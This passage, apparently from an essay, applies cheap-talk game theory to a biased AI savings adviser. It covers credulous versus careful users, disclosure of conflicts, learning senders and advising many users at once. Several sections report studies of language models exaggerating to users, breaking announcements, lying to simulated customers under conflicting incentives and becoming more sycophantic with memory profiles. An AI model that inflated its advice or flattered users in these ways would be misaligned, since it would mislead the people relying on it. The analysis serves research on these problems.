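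So far the receiver has known the correct odds of each possible bias, so her beliefs are right on average. A user who has never thought about how her adviser was trained may misjudge those odds and be wrong on average.

Suppose the adviser always reports θ + b, as the language models that knew their bias mostly did, and the user subtracts her guess g. She invests θ + b − g, so her loss is

(b − g)²

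With b = 0.12 and no discounting (g = 0), the user loses 0.0144. In the most informative equilibrium for this bias, which has two cells, she loses 0.0352. A user who naively believes a sender with this habit therefore does better than a fully rational user with a strategic sender. Any guess between −0.06 and 0.30 gives her a smaller loss than the equilibrium does.

The comparison holds only while the adviser does not respond to discounting. Its loss in this example is g², which is zero when the user believes it and grows as she subtracts more. If she learned to subtract 0.12, a strategic adviser would add another 0.12, and she would have to guess again. With such an adviser, a low loss under one guess is little help in predicting where the two will end up.

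Users can also lose by overcorrecting. If the true bias is 0.04 and a user who has read about sycophantic chatbots subtracts 0.25, she loses 0.0441, compared with 0.0016 if she had subtracted nothing.

### A mixture of credulous and careful users

A strategic adviser may not know which kind of user it is talking to. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, showed that this uncertainty can restore precise communication. Credulous receivers act on whatever they hear, so false messages harm the sender's own interests.

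Suppose a fraction α of users invest exactly what the adviser states, while the others know its strategy and work out θ. The adviser reports

m = θ + b/α

Careful users subtract b/α and invest θ, which is b below the adviser's ideal, while credulous users invest θ + b/α, which is b(1 − α)/α above it. If the adviser raised its report slightly, both groups would invest more. With squared losses, the gain from careful users is proportional to (1 − α)b and the loss from credulous users to α × b(1 − α)/α. These are equal, so the adviser has no reason to change its report. If the adviser were certain that every user was careful, nothing would stop it from exaggerating further, and precise communication would break down.

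The average investment across both groups is

(1 − α)θ + α(θ + b/α) = θ + b

so, on average, users do what the adviser wants even though many of them have decoded its message perfectly. This violates the usual prediction that a sender can't mislead its receivers on average. Anyone who looked only at average investments would find them too high by b, whatever the share of credulous users.

The formula requires that the adviser always have room to inflate its report, but a share of savings can't exceed 1. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) worked out the case with an upper limit in *Naive audience and communication bias*. The adviser still reveals low states precisely, but it has to use broad cells near the top of the scale. Their formulas give the following losses for b = 0.04.

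| Share of credulous users | Added to θ in most reports | Credulous user's loss | Careful user's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | – | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.0061 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.0347 | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| 0% | – | – | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |

The table suggests that teaching users about the adviser's bias could raise their average loss. Each user who learns of the bias benefits: when half of users are credulous, learning of it reduces a user's loss from 0.0061 to 0.0001. But as more users learn, the adviser inflates its reports further, which hurts those who remain credulous, and it reveals less to everyone else. If every user learned of the bias, the average loss would be more than four times what it is when half are credulous. Reducing b itself has no such side effect in this model.

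Ottaviani and Squintani support their account with laboratory data from Cai and Wang (2006), in which senders with a large bias chose the highest available message 57% of the time, and receivers learned more than the fully strategic theory predicts. When credulous receivers are rare enough, Crawford and Sobel's partitions are also possible equilibrium outcomes, but only if careful receivers draw rather strange conclusions from unexpected messages.

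The argument against educating users also assumes that the adviser adjusts to its audience. If it instead adds 0.04 no matter how many users know about the bias, each user who learns of it can subtract 0.04 and cut her loss from 0.0016 to zero.

### When the bias is almost common knowledge

Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, showed that even when everyone agrees that b is close to zero, the remaining confusion need not be small. In their model, both parties know that b lies between −ε and ε, both know that the other knows it, and so on. They may disagree only about where in this range b lies and about what the other believes.

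To describe such beliefs, game theorists use a type space. Each sender type has a state, a bias and a belief about which receiver type it faces, and each receiver type has a belief about the sender's type. Because these beliefs refer to types that have beliefs of their own, a type space can represent what one party thinks the other thinks, to any depth. Miura and Yamashita built theirs as a ladder. With ε = 0.01, its first steps are as follows:

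1. At the bottom, the adviser has no bias, the user is sure of this, and each is sure that the other is also at the bottom. The adviser reports θ and the user believes it.
2. One step up, an adviser with a bias of 0.01 expects a believing user and reports θ + 0.01. A user who expects this adviser subtracts 0.01.
3. On the next step, an adviser with the same bias expects the user to subtract 0.01, so it reports θ + 0.02. A user who expects this subtracts 0.02.

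Each further step can add another 0.01. A user thirty steps up the ladder subtracts 0.30, although she is certain that the bias is at most 0.01. If her adviser is at the bottom, with no bias, and truthfully reports 0.50, she invests 0.20. The ladder has no top, so any action can occur in any state for some pair of types, however small ε is.

The result requires an equilibrium in which the sender reports θ and the receiver takes the report literally whenever both commonly believe that b is zero. This seems the natural way for two parties with the same interests to talk, but the ladder depends on it as a starting point. In a babbling equilibrium, for instance, the receiver ignores the messages, so there is nothing to inflate or discount.

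Miura and Yamashita trace the damage to two disagreements that must occur together. Different receivers must interpret the same message differently, and different senders must expect different reactions to it. If either is missing, the possible actions in each state are bounded, and when ε is small and the distribution of states is reasonably smooth, their range is small on average. Neither disagreement can arise when the parties start with the same probabilities for the state and the bias, as in the models of Morgan and Stocken, Li and Madarasz, and Dimitrakas and Sarafidis. A user in those models may be unsure of b, but she and the adviser have no doubts about each other's beliefs.

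The theorem shows what can happen for some types, but not how likely those types are. Many of the beliefs on the ladder are also wrong, since a type can be certain that it faces someone it does not face. Miura and Yamashita therefore constructed a second example in which all beliefs come from a common set of odds over types, and the receiver's expected loss grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 the expected loss is about 33. But this figure comes from misunderstandings that occur about once in a million conversations and produce errors of up to 9,900, even though the bias is at most 0.01. Such large errors are possible because the state in this model can be any number, with every value equally likely. If the state had to lie between 0 and 1, misunderstandings that rare could add at most a millionth to the expected loss.

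For the savings adviser, then, the lower steps of the ladder are the main concern. If users have come to expect exaggeration, an honest adviser may have to exaggerate to be understood, and it will then mislead any user who still takes it literally. In Miura and Yamashita's example, a recommender writes "extremely good" instead of "very good" because employers discount praise.

### Publishing the bias

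An independent evaluator could measure the adviser's bias and publish the result. Regulators already require similar disclosures about human advisers, and *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) gives two American examples. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makers of drugs and medical devices report to the government their financial ties with doctors. Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission requires investment advisers to disclose financial conflicts to their clients.

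In theory, publishing the adviser's bias can either help or hurt the user. In the examples above, it would reduce her loss from 0.0370 to 0.0208 when the adviser is either aligned or a salesman. It would raise her loss slightly when the bias is either 0.04 or 0.26, and more than quadruple it when the bias is equally likely to be +0.08 or −0.08. All three results assume that the adviser is strategic and that it and the user coordinate on the equilibria described.

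Miura and Yamashita's result supports publishing a single estimate of b that both parties accept. They suggest that their assumptions fit a situation where each party has its own reliable estimate of b. More accurate private estimates wouldn't remove the problem, because the parties could still disagree about what the other had found. A shared public estimate would, even with a margin of error. It has to reach the adviser as well as the user, which isn't guaranteed when developers freeze a model's weights before evaluators test it.

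Experiments with people show that disclosure can fail even when everyone receives the information. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews a study in which advisers helped others estimate the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more. A study of house prices also found that disclosure left the people who received the advice worse off.

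According to Loewenstein and colleagues, some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, although a smaller group held back for fear of seeming too obviously biased. Disclosure also seemed to make advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since people judged misleading advice less unethical when a warning came first.

In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one with more than twice the expected value of the other. Conflicted advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if the conflict was not disclosed, and 81% took it if it was. Choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They were reluctant to imply that the adviser was corrupt, or to seem unwilling to help once the adviser's interest had been disclosed. *The Burden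 of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on this effect.

These findings seem to conflict with Chung and Harbaugh's finding that experts lied less when clients knew their incentives. The difference may be that Chung and Harbaugh's experts earned nothing if a suspicious client walked away, whereas an adviser in the coin study could only gain by pushing the estimate up. Deck and Tracy found in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect, though disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

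None of these experiments used an AI adviser, and some of the mechanisms may not carry over. A user probably worries less about insulting a chatbot than about insulting her doctor, but she is just as likely to start from the figure she hears and adjust it too little. A warning from an outside evaluator also resembles the more favourable conditions in the die-roll studies, where people followed bad advice far less often if someone other than the adviser told them privately about the conflict. The pressure to comply came from both sides knowing that the chooser knew about the conflict. This is awkward for the theory, because the shared knowledge that would stop Miura and Yamashita's ladder also made people comply.

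Publishing an adviser's divergence is most clearly useful when the adviser has a fixed habit and the evaluator publishes enough detail. The adviser trained by optimists, for example, has a divergence of 0.25(0.66 − θ), which averages 0.04. If it states the figure it aims at, a user who takes that figure at face value has an expected loss of 0.0068. If the evaluator publishes only the average and she subtracts 0.04 from every figure, her expected loss falls to 0.0052. But when the wise share θ is 0.9, the adviser says 0.84, and subtracting 0.04 moves her estimate further from the true value, to 0.80. If the evaluator publishes the whole curve, she can subtract 0.165 from the stated figure and divide by 0.75 to recover θ exactly.

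## What senders and receivers learn over repeated rounds

A user who has misjudged the savings adviser can revise her view of it once she sees how far off its figures were, and further training can adjust the adviser to the way she now responds. Crawford and Sobel's theory does not guarantee that two parties who learn this way will ever reach one of its equilibria.

### How reports inflate

Suppose the adviser's objective is for every investment to be 0.04 above the wise share, θ, and the user subtracts whatever exaggeration she found in the previous round. In round 1 she takes the figures at face value, so the adviser states θ + 0.04 and gets its target investment. In round 2 she subtracts 0.04, and it states θ + 0.08. In round 3 she subtracts 0.08, and it states θ + 0.12. These are the same steps as in Miura and Yamashita's ladder of beliefs, but here each step takes a round.

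When the wise share is 0.60, the adviser reports 0.64 in the first round, 0.68 in the second and 0.72 in the third. By round 10 it reports 1.00, the maximum, for every wise share from 0.60 up. By round 25 it reports 1.00 whatever the wise share is, so its advice conveys no information.

Subtraction stops being a sensible rule long before that. A user who hears 1.00 in round 10 subtracts 0.36 and invests 0.64, although the wise shares that lead to this report average 0.80. If she invested 0.80 instead, an adviser that saw 0.60 and wanted her to invest 0.64 would do better to report a lower figure. So the fact that different wise shares all lead to a report of 1.00 can slow the inflation, provided the user takes it into account.

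Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, showed where the process ends if she does. In each round of their model, both parties respond optimally to what the other did before. Suppose the adviser has four phrases, and each at first covers a quarter of the scale. The user invests the midpoint of each cell, and the adviser then picks the phrase that brings her closest to θ + b. After one such exchange, the boundary t(j) has moved to

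[t(j−1) + 2t(j) + t(j+1)]/4 − b

With b = 0.04, the boundaries 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 become 0.21, 0.46 and 0.71, and then 0.18, 0.42 and 0.68. This is inflation too, since the adviser uses its highest phrase for lower and lower shares. But the user's response to that phrase also falls, from 0.875 toward 0.755, which gives the adviser less reason to use it. With each exchange, the boundaries move roughly 15% of the remaining distance to 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, their values in the four-cell equilibrium.

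Gordon and colleagues proved that the parties reach the most informative equilibrium from any starting point in the uniform-quadratic game, and in other games that meet a regularity condition of Crawford and Sobel's. The result requires enough messages, and both parties must treat them as ordered from low to high. The ordering rules out babbling. If the adviser never uses its lowest phrase, the user assumes it would mean a wise share of zero. An adviser that sees a share near zero prefers the user's response to that phrase over the response it gets under babbling, so it begins to use the phrase. In Gordon's earlier analysis, which tracked cells but not messages, an exchange could remove a boundary but never add one.

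If the savings adviser has more phrases than the equilibrium requires, it ends up using only the highest ones. With ten phrases running from "almost nothing" to "everything", it would use the top four, and its users would learn to read the seventh as "almost nothing".

### An adviser that learns by trial and error

Parties in that model know their own payoffs and the other side's whole previous strategy, whereas a trained adviser has only the rewards it received for what it tried. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies such a sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Its example is a rental platform like Airbnb that suggests prices to hosts and adjusts its suggestions based on what they do.

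Their sender uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(θ, m), for each pair of state and message, which estimates the payoff from sending m in state θ. After each round it updates only the entry it used:

new Q(θ, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(θ, m) + α × payoff

The payoff is the usual one for a sender with bias b, plus random noise, and α is the learning rate. The full rule also includes a term for future payoffs, but this makes no qualitative difference because the states in different rounds are independent.

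In each state, the sender usually chooses messages with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the message's entry for that state and a lower temperature τ favours the best entry more strongly. With a small probability ε, it picks a message at random. The main simulations used 21 states, a learning rate α of 0.05 and ε = 0.001, and lowered τ gradually to 0.0001. If a message's entry is −0.0100 and the sender tries it and gets a payoff of −0.0020, the entry rises by 0.0004 to −0.0096. At the final temperature, that rise multiplies the odds of choosing the message by e⁴, or about 55.

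The receiver knows the sender's current probabilities, rather than learning by trial and error. After each message, she invests an amount equal to the average state in which the sender sends it, as the theory prescribes. She doesn't try to influence what the algorithm learns, because she is one of many users. Calvano and colleagues proved that their results also hold for a receiver who learns gradually, as long as she learns much faster than the sender.

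#### No bias

When b = 0, babbling is unstable. If chance makes one message slightly more common at high states, the user's response to it rises slightly. Sending that message at those states then gives the sender a higher payoff, so the sender uses it there even more often. Calvano and colleagues measured the gain from communication as the share of the babbling loss that it removes. They proved that this share has a minimum across all stable outcomes, which is 98% with 21 states and approaches 100% as the states become finer.

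The bound follows from three properties of stable outcomes. The sender reveals the middle state, each message covers a group of consecutive states, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one. In the worst case with 21 states, the ten states on either side of the middle form groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest at the ends of the scale.

In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the sender ended up removing between 98.0% and 99.5% of the loss. Runs that began with full honesty did slightly better, between 98.5% and 99.7%, but none stayed fully honest, because of experimentation. If 20% of an otherwise honest adviser's messages are random, as they might be early in training, a user who hears 0.90 invests only 0.82, because the message might mean nothing. To get the user to invest 0.90, the adviser has to say 1.00. So it exaggerates toward the ends of the scale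 even though its objective matches the user's, and states near the ends come to share a message. As with experts who care about their reputation, the advice is coarse without any conflict over the action, but here the categories get wider toward both ends of the scale.

#### Positive bias

Calvano and colleagues proved that no equilibrium is stable when the bias b is greater than half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states that threshold is 0.025, and the savings adviser's bias is 0.04. Crawford and Sobel's partitions have fewer cells than there are messages, so a sender that uses one message per cell has some left over, which it sends only when it experiments. The user learns nothing from a leftover message and invests 0.5. In the four-cell equilibrium for b = 0.04, an adviser that sees 0.46 gets an investment of 0.345, but its ideal investment is 0.50, so it switches to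 a leftover message and the equilibrium breaks down. If the sender instead spreads each cell over several messages, small chance differences between them grow until the pattern collapses.

Their simulations, with biases such as 0.1 and 0.2, settled into cycles. The sender permanently merged the highest states into one message. Below a cutoff, it came close to revealing each state, but the messages kept changing because the sender at each state learned to imitate the sender at a higher one. This is the same inflation as in the savings example, except that it never reaches a limit. Once the sender at every state has moved to a higher message, the lowest message is left unused and comes to mean "no news". The sender at a state near the middle then starts using it, and the imitation begins again from there.

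Both parties did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium. As long as the user responds optimally, the adviser's expected loss exceeds hers by b² even out of equilibrium, so more informative advice helps both. A fully rational adviser would exploit every trusting response immediately and destroy the trust, whereas a slow learner leaves most of its messages informative for a while. Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a platform able to compute the best equilibrium would earn more by letting the algorithm make its recommendations. They proved that play can't settle, but showed only by simulation that the cycles are informative.

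If experimentation (τ) declines very slowly, an unbiased sender nearly always learns to be fully honest, but a biased sender ends up in a worse cycle. A developer who doesn't know whether the adviser is biased therefore can't choose a rate of decline that suits both cases.

Real users would struggle to follow changing meanings, since the same message could mean a tenth of their savings one month and half the next. Calvano and colleagues tried two ways to keep meanings stable, adding a small penalty for departing from literal meaning and having a fraction of users take messages literally. The same learning patterns appeared, and the sender settled on the natural vocabulary.

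### Two learners at the same speed

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) let the receiver learn by trial and error too. She keeps her own table, with an entry for each message-action pair, and both players update their tables by almost the same rule as above. The game has six states, 0.2 apart, and eleven possible actions. The rate of experimentation falls toward zero over the rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. Each simulation could run for up to ten million rounds, but most converged in under a million.

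Every run in the main setting converged, most of them to an exact equilibrium. In the rest, the sender and receiver could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by responding optimally. The sender's messages conveyed steadily less information as the bias b rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They tended to drop to the latter when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this game.

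These results only partly support the usual assumption that the parties reach the most informative equilibrium. Full honesty is an equilibrium at biases below 0.1 because the states are far enough apart, but the learners reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already at the less informative equilibrium that becomes the most informative one above 0.1. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the most informative equilibrium.

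The main findings held with more or fewer states, messages and actions, and with other loss functions. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if she had ignored the sender, while the sender did better than under babbling. The receiver's loss can't occur in equilibrium, since she could always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation, though they suspected that some messages left her with several equally good actions.

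### Why the two studies disagree

| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Responds optimally at once | Learns as fast as the sender |
| Random experiments | Continue at a low rate | Die out |
| States | 21 | 6 |
| Play with a positive bias | Endless cycles | Near equilibrium |
| Information compared with the best equilibrium | More | The same or less |

The number of states can't explain the conflict. With six states, Calvano and colleagues' instability theorem would apply to biases above 0.1, the range in which Condorelli and Furlan's learners matched the theory best.

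Continued experimentation probably matters a great deal. In the first study, the sender never fully abandons a message, so the receiver keeps seeing it at random and keeps answering with 0.5, which draws the sender away from any equilibrium. Once experiments stop, the receiver's entries for an abandoned message also stop changing. Condorelli and Furlan saw this when they gave the sender nine messages for six states. The sender learned to avoid the spare messages, and the receiver's responses gave it no reason to return to them.

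The receiver's learning speed could also be responsible. A receiver who always knows the current policy adjusts as soon as the sender shifts a message, which prompts the sender to shift again. A receiver who learns gradually responds to a mixture of the message's recent meanings, which may dampen the cycle. But neither study varied the receiver's relative speed while holding experimentation constant, so it is unknown how much speed and experimentation each contribute.

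Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender would be worse off. The sender would adjust to responses the receiver had already given up and overcorrect, which might widen the cycles or cause communication to collapse into babbling. Communication did not collapse between Condorelli and Furlan's learners, but their receiver learned as fast as the sender.

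How quickly an AI adviser learns depends on how often its developer retrains it. Regular users had months to learn the habits of each GPT-4o version, but few programmers could learn those of a Composer version that Cursor may replace within hours. The adviser also keeps experimenting for as long as training continues, because reinforcement learning relies on trying varied answers. Frequent retraining therefore combines continued experimentation with a receiver that learns slowly, and neither study analysed that combination.

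### Learning without convergence in earlier models

Earlier research had also found that messages can carry information when play is out of equilibrium. In *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), the philosopher Elliott Wagner studied a signalling game in which sender and receiver have completely opposed interests, with payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, the messages carry no information. Wagner let both populations evolve under the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Play moved chaotically without ever settling, and the messages carried some information along the way.

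*When Less is More* (2025) describes a simpler game in which senders either report a coin flip truthfully or lie, and receivers either believe them or don't. When interests are opposed and the populations are infinite, the replicator dynamic predicts regular, endless cycles, because any strategy that becomes common can be exploited.

These are extreme cases, but a savings adviser with b = 0.04 shares most of its user's interests. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, systematically varied the degree of common interest in an evolutionary model and found that it strongly predicted how much information the sender conveyed. They also found rare cases in which substantial communication persisted with almost no common interest. So the general link between conflict and lost information doesn't require rational parties, although it has exceptions that equilibrium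 theory would miss.

Computer scientists have studied the question with neural networks. According to Condorelli and Furlan, these networks learned to communicate when their interests coincided, but mostly failed in early work on conflicting interests. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, was an important exception because its networks communicated despite a bias. The researchers placed Crawford and Sobel's game on a circle. Nobody had worked out the equilibria for that version, so they couldn't compare their results with the theory's prediction. A circle also has no upper end where inflated reports could merge.

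### Language models over several rounds

A language model can adapt over repeated rounds without any change in its weights, because it can read what happened in earlier rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately wrote a plan, announced what it would do, heard the other announcements and acted. It then saw the results and rated how far it trusted the others. The announcements are cheap talk, but they concern the speaker's own next action, so the games have no hidden state and nothing that corresponds to the bias parameter b.

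The models behaved differently from one another over repeated rounds. In one game, five diners split a bill, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcements 100% of the time in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke them at least 90% of the time throughout. In a game where someone has to volunteer for a lower payoff, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements more often over time, from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues caution that even the improvements could reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategic learning.

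The rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of lost information. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke theirs 98.4% of the time in the diners' game, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They still earned 2.99 on average, out of a maximum of 3.00 if all ordered the same meal. A listener who knows that an announcement is nearly always false can reverse it. But when Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

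Inflation also requires a strategic sender, one that adjusts to how much the receiver believes it, and there is some evidence that language models don't do this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied how much a simulated customer trusted an AI agent at the start. Across 18 models, agents that hadn't been told to lie did so in about 24 to 25% of the relevant rounds at every level of trust. Trust mainly affected whether the lies succeeded and whether the customer detected them.

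The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested took only the first step of the inflation illustration, since no later round gave them a reason to add more. Training only the sender would produce the same result if the receiver were credulous. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to persuade another whose weights stay frozen. If the frozen receiver invests whatever figure the sender reports, the sender's best policy is to report θ + 0.04 throughout training. Ordinary post-training often resembles this, because the reward model usually stays the same during a run. Further inflation would have to happen across runs, as developers collect new ratings from users who have adjusted to the last version.

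### The bias stays in the reward

In both Q-learning studies and in Gordon and colleagues' model, the sender's payoff includes the term b. The analyst sets its value before the first round, and it stays fixed even over ten million rounds. The sender and receiver learn which messages to send and how to interpret them, but the sender's preferences don't change. These models can therefore test whether learners reach Crawford and Sobel's equilibria under a given conflict of interest, but they can't show how users' feedback changes that conflict.

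Other recent models of learning also fix the sender's objective. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) studies whether a sender and receiver can learn to respond optimally to each other, but the sender's reward function is fixed. The sender also commits to a probability of telling the receiver her best action, so the messages are not cheap talk.

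Some related economic models let the conflict of interest vary. In Antić and Persico's model, the parties deliberately choose their conflict before they talk, and in *Who Says What* (2026), members of a communication network choose their biases in response to one another. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), preferences evolve alongside deception and also serve as messages. In Heller and Sturrock's *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (2017), partners promise each other effort on a joint project, and evolution tends to select people who suffer moderate psychological discomfort when they break their word. Training differs from evolution in that it favours what the grader rewards rather than what benefits the agent. No published model seems to combine Crawford and Sobel's hidden state with a bias trained by the receivers' feedback.

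A toy calculation, also not from any published source, shows what such a model could add. Suppose raters like investments slightly above the wise share, and like them higher still once they are used to encouragement. Each new version of the adviser then has a bias of

next b = 0.01 + 0.75 × (average excess in users' investments under the last version)

If users always know the current version's habits, their investments are right on average, so the excess is zero and b stays at 0.01. If they correct only for the previous version's exaggeration, as in the inflation illustration, they overinvest by b each time. The bias then rises from 0.01 to 0.0175, 0.023 and 0.027 in successive versions, and approaches 0.04. If users later caught up, it would fall back to 0.01. How fast users learn thus determines the adviser's aims as well as its language, and an analyst who measured b in the first version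 could later find that it had grown almost fourfold.

A serious model would need to replace the invented 0.75 with a rule for how ratings depend on what users have come to expect, and specify how quickly users learn to interpret each version relative to how often the developer retrains it. It would also need to allow the learned objective to differ from what the ratings reward, since a mere habit of warm phrasing would not grow stronger when users changed how they interpreted it.

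## One advisor serving many principals

A bias parameter b describes one sender and one receiver, but the savings adviser answers many people with the same weights. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users a week, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, describe the same plan for a café. Ana has a good pension and could wisely invest 0.6 of her savings, while Ben supports two children and should invest 0.4. Neither mentions these circumstances, so the adviser aims at 0.5 for both. Its divergence is −0.1 for Ana and +0.1 for Ben, so no single b fits both.

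Keeping a separate b for each user would solve the problem if the adviser's dealings with Ana did not affect its dealings with Ben. But they often do, because what a sender can credibly tell one person depends on who else will hear it.

### Public and private talk

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that wants a good credit rating and modest wage demands. It wants both of these whether its finances are strong or weak, so neither the rating agency nor the union can believe what it says in private. Suppose a good rating is worth 3 to the firm when it is strong and 1 when it is weak, and modest wage demands are worth 1 when it is strong and 3 when it is weak. In a public statement, a strong firm that claimed to be weak would give up 3 to gain 1, and so would a weak firm that claimed to be strong. The firm therefore tells the truth in public,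 and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

They also describe the reverse, subversion, in which a sender that would be honest with one audience is no longer honest when a second is present. For example, the writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it. In their two-state model, a sender that would be honest with each audience in private is always honest in public too. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found exceptions when the sender can be of three types.

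Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, brought the idea into Crawford and Sobel's game. Let Ana and Ben now be in the same financial position, so that the wise share θ is the same for both. The adviser wants Ana to invest θ + b_A and Ben to invest θ + b_B, and its loss is the sum of the two squared misses. In private, it plays a separate game with each of them. In public, both hear the same message. If they started with the same beliefs about θ, they draw the same conclusion and choose the same investment a, so the adviser's loss is

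(a − θ − b_A)² + (a − θ − b_B)² = 2(a − θ − b̄)² + (b_A − b_B)²/2

where b̄ is the average of b_A and b_B. The last term doesn't depend on a, so no message can change it. The adviser therefore speaks as it would to a single receiver with a bias of b̄.

Suppose the adviser wants Ana to invest 0.3 more than is wise and Ben 0.3 less. Both gaps are larger than 1/4, so only babbling is possible with either of them in private. In public the average gap is zero, so the adviser can reveal θ exactly. If it overstated θ by d and both believed it, Ana's investment would miss the adviser's target by 0.3 − d and Ben's by 0.3 + d. The squares add up to 0.18 + 2d², which is lowest when d = 0. The adviser also does better in public, where its expected loss is 0.18 instead of 0.3467.

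Suppose the gap is 0 with Ana and 0.6 with Ben. In private, the adviser can tell Ana everything and Ben nothing. In public, the average gap is 0.3, so the adviser can tell neither of them anything, and Ana loses all the benefit of an adviser whose objective matches hers. Goltsman and Pavlov work through the same two situations with slightly different numbers. The table adds two milder conflicts.

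| Gap with Ana | Gap with Ben | Ana's loss, private | Ben's loss, private | Loss of each, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0377 |

In the last two rows, Ben learns something in public only because Ana is also listening, and Ana does worse as a result. The adviser's expected loss is always Ana's and Ben's combined loss plus b_A² + b_B², so it prefers whichever setting makes their combined loss smaller. It would speak publicly if the gap with Ben were 0.26 and privately if it were 0.4.

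When audiences differ in size, the average gap is weighted by each audience's share. If 70% of listeners are like Ana in the first row and 30% are like Ben, the average gap is 0.12, and public talk can convey only two broad categories. The advisor can be fully honest in public only if the weighted gaps cancel exactly. Ana and Ben don't need to share prior beliefs in that case, because an exact figure leaves them nothing to disagree about. They do need to share them when the advisor reports only a broad category, because a pessimist and an optimist would interpret it differently.

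A sender may also prefer to say nothing in public even when it could speak and be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both will stay as long as each has a fair chance, but an honest announcement would drive one away. In the laboratory experiments of *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication. Senders also conveyed more information in games where the theory permits honesty than in games where it permits only babbling.

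### Whether an assistant's advice is public

A public statement restrains the sender because it can't tell Ana one lie and Ben another. A model that advises both with the same weights can do that if the conversation reveals who is asking. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that their result also describes a sender facing one receiver whose bias it doesn't know. So an adviser that can't distinguish Ana from Ben can be restrained in the same way even if neither hears the other's advice, because it has to give both the same answer.

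Memory and profiles remove that anonymity. Suppose half of all users are like Ana, with a gap of +0.3, and half are like Ben, with a gap of −0.3. A profile lets the adviser guess a user's type correctly with probability p. When it guesses that a user is like Ana, the average gap is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3(2p − 1). When it guesses that a user is like Ben, the average gap is −0.3(2p − 1). If users can see their profiles and so know the adviser's guess, the usual formulas give their losses.

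| Guesses that are right | Size of average gap | Most cells | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 3 | 0.0189 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 2 | 0.0532 |
| 92% | 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 |

The adviser's aims for each kind of user are the same in every row, and only its ability to recognise the user changes. Where the gaps are 0 and 0.6, recognition has the opposite effect on Ana. If the adviser guesses correctly 90% of the time, its average gap when it guesses that the user is Ana is 0.06, and she loses 0.0189 instead of 0.0833. Whether personalisation makes advice more or less credible therefore depends on how the gaps are distributed across users, and nobody has measured that distribution for a deployed assistant.

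*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* measured how far models' answers depend on the user, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, who sent an average of 90 queries each. When models received a memory profile distilled from these conversations, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Explanations of political topics moved toward the user's own views only when the model could infer those views. Participants judged GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences about their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%.

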